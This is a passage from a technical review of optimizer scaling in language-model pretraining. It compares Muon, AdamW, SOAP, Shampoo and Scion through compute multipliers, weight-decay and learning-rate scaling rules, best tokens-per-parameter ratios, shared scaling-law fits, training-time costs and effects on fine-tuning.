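The entries of an Adam update all have roughly the same size and tend to line up with the layer's input. A layer that is twice as wide adds up twice as many aligned terms, so its output changes twice as much, and the learning rate has to fall as 1/width. Muon's update has equal strength in every direction, which limits how much it can change the output, so its learning rate can stay the same if a matrix's rows and columns grow in proportion.

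μP comes from a theory of infinitely wide networks, and it worked badly for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo at realistic widths. Qiu and colleagues fixed this by dividing each weight matrix into blocks of at most 512 × 512 entries and applying the optimizer to each block separately.

Their rule for weight decay comes from experiment. The best value of ηλ, the fraction by which the weights shrink at each step, fell roughly in proportion to 1/width for all the optimizers they tested. A constant λ produces this scaling in AdamW, because its η already falls as 1/width. Muon's η doesn't fall, so a constant λ makes its weight decay too strong in wide models.

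The speedups depended on how the learning rate and weight decay were adjusted for model size. When Qiu and colleagues kept both constant across sizes, the speedups of all three optimizers shrank rapidly with scale. Correcting only one of the two settings did not prevent this. When they reduced both in proportion to 1/width for Muon, a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speedup multiplier at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

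To check the correct rules, they halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models. None of the changes lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, about the difference between identical runs. But the best learning rate fell slowly as models grew, so the rules may fail at much larger sizes.

The multiplier stayed level over this range, which is evidence that Muon did not raise the exponent by much. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grew about 54-fold from the smallest model to the largest. If Muon had raised the exponent from 0.050 to 0.055, its multiplier would have grown by a factor of 1.5, from 1.4 to 2.1, and Qiu and colleagues would have seen it. An increase to 0.051 would have raised the multiplier by only 8%, which they could easily have missed.

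The mixture-of-experts comparison by Hägele and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their fitted exponents for AdamW, Muon and the variant MuonMD were nearly identical, at about 0.05. At a loss of 2.635, the multiplier was 1.55 for Muon (interval 1.49 to 1.63) and 2.01 for MuonMD. The intervals reflect scatter among the runs but not tuning error.

### Do the scaling rules explain the decline?

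They probably explain most of it. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's weight decay did not need retuning, so they kept it constant as models grew. But they checked only widths from 512 to 1,024, over which the 1/width rule would change it just twofold. A compromise value could have come within 0.0064 nats of the best loss at both ends of that range and still been a poor choice at 1,536, the width of their largest model.

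Their check at 1.2 billion parameters also gave AdamW an advantage. They ran a full sweep for AdamW and found that the predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best loss. They did not report a similar sweep for Muon, so any error in its predicted learning rate would have worsened its result.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, links the shrinking gains to constant weight decay as well. It proposes replacing weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed. On models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, measured in tokens, as baselines with weight decay. This speedup doesn't measure Muon's lead over Adam, because Hyperball can be added to Adam too.

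This explanation is incomplete. Wen and colleagues retuned Muon's learning rate at each size up to 520 million parameters, so their setup was better than the constant settings that Qiu and colleagues showed to fail. The figure of 1.1 also comes from runs on eight times as much data as Chinchilla recommends, while Qiu and colleagues tested only the recommended amount. Qiu and colleagues used batches of about 131,000 tokens, less than a third the size of Wen's smallest. Small batches usually favor AdamW, so 1.4 may understate what matrix-preconditioned optimizers save in large runs. Rerunning Wen's largest models with a smaller weight decay for Muon would settle the question.

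### A lower ratio of tokens to parameters

An optimizer that only makes each token more useful should lower the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Qiu and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla's Approach 2, varying model size at fixed compute budgets. The best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon.

According to the formula derived earlier for a shifted ratio, a multiplier of 1.4 should lower Adam's ratio from 9.6 to about 6.8. The measured ratio fell by a factor of 1.3, which is close to the prediction for an experiment of this size. The results at individual budgets are much less regular.

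| Compute budget | Adam | Muon | Adam's ratio / Muon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 190M model | 13.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Of the 380M model | 11.5 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Of the 640M model | 8.8 | 7.3 | 1.2 |

The best ratio of tokens to parameters falls with compute for Adam and rises slightly for Muon. The smallest and largest budgets give allocation exponents for N of about 0.59 for Adam and 0.48 for Muon, but three budgets covering an 11-fold range aren't enough to establish these exponents. At the largest budget, the best Muon model was only 5% wider than the best Adam model, which corresponds to a 20% difference in tokens per parameter. A slightly different choice of widths could have changed the trend.

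The direction of the shift is more reliable than its size, since Muon's ratio was lower than Adam's at all three budgets. Because of this shift, comparisons at 20 tokens per parameter slightly understate how much compute Muon saves. With the exponents of the corrected Chinchilla fit, training at that ratio wastes about 5% of the compute for Adam and 9% for Muon.

Both ratios are well below Chinchilla's 20. Qiu and colleagues think careful tuning is one reason, because a well-tuned model gets more from each token. With a tiny learning rate, by contrast, any model would need a huge number of steps, and the best ratio would be very high. Porian and colleagues also found a ratio below 20 after tuning, between 14 and 16.

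Their other reason, data quality, is less convincing. They argue that FineWeb, their collection of filtered web pages, has more information per token than C4, which they say Hoffmann and colleagues used. But Hoffmann and colleagues used MassiveText for their main runs and C4 only as a check, and Meta's sweep for Llama 3 gave 41 tokens per parameter on carefully selected data.

### The ratio in nanochat

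Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open codebase for training language models, offers another estimate made with Muon. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes using Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the embeddings and a few other parameters. The current recipe takes about three hours and about $73 to train a model that outperforms the largest GPT-2.

Blockchain News' *nanochat miniseries v1 scaling laws and compute optimal llms* reports Karpathy's first fit, from January 7, 2026. The best N and D both grew with compute with an exponent of about 0.5, as in Chinchilla, but the best ratio was 8 tokens per parameter. The project's documentation, Mintlify's *scaling laws*, now gives 10.5, from a sweep at four budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Wang (2026) notes that the fastest recipe still uses 8 to save time.

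These figures support an exponent near 0.5 under Muon, but without a matching AdamW sweep they can't show that Muon lowered the ratio. The ratio also depends on what counts as a parameter. Nanochat counts the transformer's weight matrices and the output layer. It leaves out the input embeddings and the value embeddings, extra lookup tables that add many parameters but almost no compute. Counting every parameter would give a lower ratio.

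### Why separate exponents are unreliable

The most direct way to test whether an optimizer changes the exponents is to fit Chinchilla's formula to each optimizer's runs and compare the results. Volkova and colleagues tried this with AdamW, Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. They did over 250 training runs on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Half of the comparison used Llama-style models trained on FineWeb, and half used the design of OLMo 2, an open model family, with the ClimbMix dataset.

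Their separate fits for AdamW and Muon were as follows.

| | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4,966 ± 4,612 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1,084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 1,148 ± 133 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |

Both exponents look clearly lower for Muon than for AdamW, but the other constants are evidence against concluding that Muon scales worse. The next table shows what the two formulas give for a model with 500 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Because the published exponents are rounded, the parameter and data terms are accurate only to about 10%.

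| | Irreducible loss | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.11 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 2.47 |
| Muon | 1.90 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 2.42 |

Muon is better overall, but only because its irreducible loss is 0.21 nats lower. Irreducible loss is a property of the text, so an optimizer should not be able to change it. By the same formulas, a 10-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on a trillion tokens would reach a loss of about 2.08 nats, which AdamW could not reach with any amount of compute.

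The formulas go wrong because different constants can produce almost the same curve over the range of the experiment. Raising α by 0.03 makes N^α about 1.8 times as large for a model with 300 million parameters, but the parameter term at that size doesn't change if A grows by the same factor. Across a 30-fold range of model sizes, small changes in E and the data term can offset most of the remaining difference.

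Volkova and colleagues refitted the scaling law repeatedly, leaving out a different run each time. The fitted constants changed a lot, but A and α changed together, as did B and β, so A / N^α and B / D^β stayed nearly the same. Predictions within the fitted range therefore remained accurate. This makes a difference in fitted exponents weak evidence of a real difference in scaling, and Wen's forecast for Muon at 7 billion parameters has the same weakness.

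### One set of exponents for five optimizers

Volkova and colleagues propose a formula in which all optimizers share the same five constants:

L = E + A / (ρ_N × N)^α + B / (ρ_D × D)^β.

They fit E, A, α, B and β to the AdamW runs and hold them fixed for the other optimizers. Each of those has only two constants of its own, ρ_D for how useful it makes each token and ρ_N for how useful it makes each parameter, both relative to AdamW. The last two columns of the table give the compute multiplier, which is the product of ρ_D and ρ_N.

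| Optimizer | ρ_N, OLMo | ρ_D, OLMo | ρ_N, Llama | ρ_D, Llama | Multiplier, OLMo | Multiplier, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Since ρ_N is close to 1 throughout, the optimizers differ from AdamW almost entirely in how much they get from each token, as Hoffmann's derivation of the formula assumes. This also agrees with the allocation experiment. On the Llama models, Muon's values imply that its best ratio of tokens to parameters is about a quarter below AdamW's, and Qiu and colleagues measured it at 23% below. On the OLMo models, Muon's values imply a best ratio about half of AdamW's.

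Qiu and colleagues also trained Llama-style models on FineWeb and found a multiplier of 1.4 for Muon, the same as here. With the OLMo design and different text, however, Muon's multiplier is 2.0, close to the 1.9 that Liu and colleagues reported. Muon's savings therefore vary even when researchers use the same tuning procedure. Because the architecture and the dataset changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the difference.

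SOAP outperforms Muon on both families. All the runs used at least 30 tokens per parameter, and Wen and colleagues had also found that SOAP overtakes Muon on long runs.

Volkova and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to models with fewer than a billion parameters and predicting the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. For every optimizer, the shared formula's mean squared error was less than half that of the separate fits.

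### How far to trust the shared formula

Better predictions do not prove that the exponents are equal. Even if it is slightly wrong, a formula with two free constants is less likely than one with five to fail badly outside the range it was fitted to. The test also extended model size only modestly, so a small difference in exponents would barely affect the predictions.

Within the fitted range, the shared formula fits Muon clearly worse than a separate fit does. Its error is about 6 times the separate fit's published error on the Llama models and about 27 times on the OLMo models. The separate fit's extra flexibility alone can't explain this, because that fit also predicted the left-out runs accurately. Muon's curves therefore seem to differ from AdamW's in a way that rescaling N and D doesn't capture. The difference could be in the exponents or come from settings that suited some sizes better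 than others.

One concern is that Volkova and colleagues tuned most settings on the 50-million-parameter model and reused them for models up to 30 times larger, retuning only the learning rate. Weight decay was presumably among the reused settings, but Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's saving depends on reducing it as models get wider. Another concern is that the batch size stayed at 524,288 tokens throughout, which is large for a small model on a short run.

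Every run used more than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, while the best ratio for Muon in the other experiments was around 7 to 10. Using the formula to choose a compute-optimal model therefore means extrapolating in both ratio and size.

The theory in the same paper suggests that different optimizers have different exponents, as in the spectral models described earlier. It treats training as gradient descent on a quadratic loss with a power-law spectrum, and the excess loss falls as the number of steps to the power −ω. For an accelerated version of gradient descent, the power is −(ω + 1).

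To reconcile this with their formula, Volkova and colleagues assume that the theoretical loss and the measured loss are on different scales. They convert one to the other by raising the data term to the power of β/ω, using each optimizer's own ω, which gives every optimizer the exponent β by construction. If the conversion were the same for both optimizers and ω were 1, acceleration would double β, from 0.38 to 0.76 in the AdamW fit. The theory is simplified and leaves out noise and matrix-preconditioned optimizers, so it doesn't prove that Muon raises the exponent, but it doesn't support a constant share either.

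### Training time and fine-tuning

All these multipliers are based on tokens or the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes, and leave out the time the optimizer takes. Volkova and colleagues refitted the OLMo runs with measured training time in place of D. The efficiency factor for time was 1.44 for SOAP, 1.26 for Scion, 1.11 for Shampoo and only 1.01 for Muon. Muon's ρ_N rose from 0.96 to 1.22 in the same fit, so part of its advantage moved from the other constant to ρ_N.

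This version of the formula can't be used to divide a budget, because its second term depends only on total time. A larger model therefore always lowers the predicted loss, however few tokens it can train on. Volkova and colleagues also warn that the values depend heavily on hardware and software.

An inefficient implementation can remove Muon's advantage. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon from identical starting points on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon did better in every main comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on the language models by training time. The standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. This overhead matters much less with large batches and efficient code. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced it to under 10%.

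Muon also depended more on tuning in that benchmark. With a randomly chosen configuration from those tested, its average shortfall was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A developer who can do only a few trial runs may therefore gain less from Muon than the tuned comparisons suggest.

An optimizer that reaches a lower pretraining loss may not keep its advantage through later stages of training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with Muon did better after fine-tuning when the pretraining dataset was small, but models pretrained with AdamW did better when it was large enough. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters.

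Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in a model's relative margin, which is the gap between the correct token's score and the wrong tokens' scores, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. Fine-tuning disturbs all the scores, and a model with a larger relative margin is less likely to stop ranking the correct token first. Models trained with Muon had the larger relative margin after short pretraining, but models trained with AdamW had it after long pretraining. Developers now train most models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter and then fine-tune them, so for many models a compute multiplier based on pretraining loss could overstate how much compute Muon saves.
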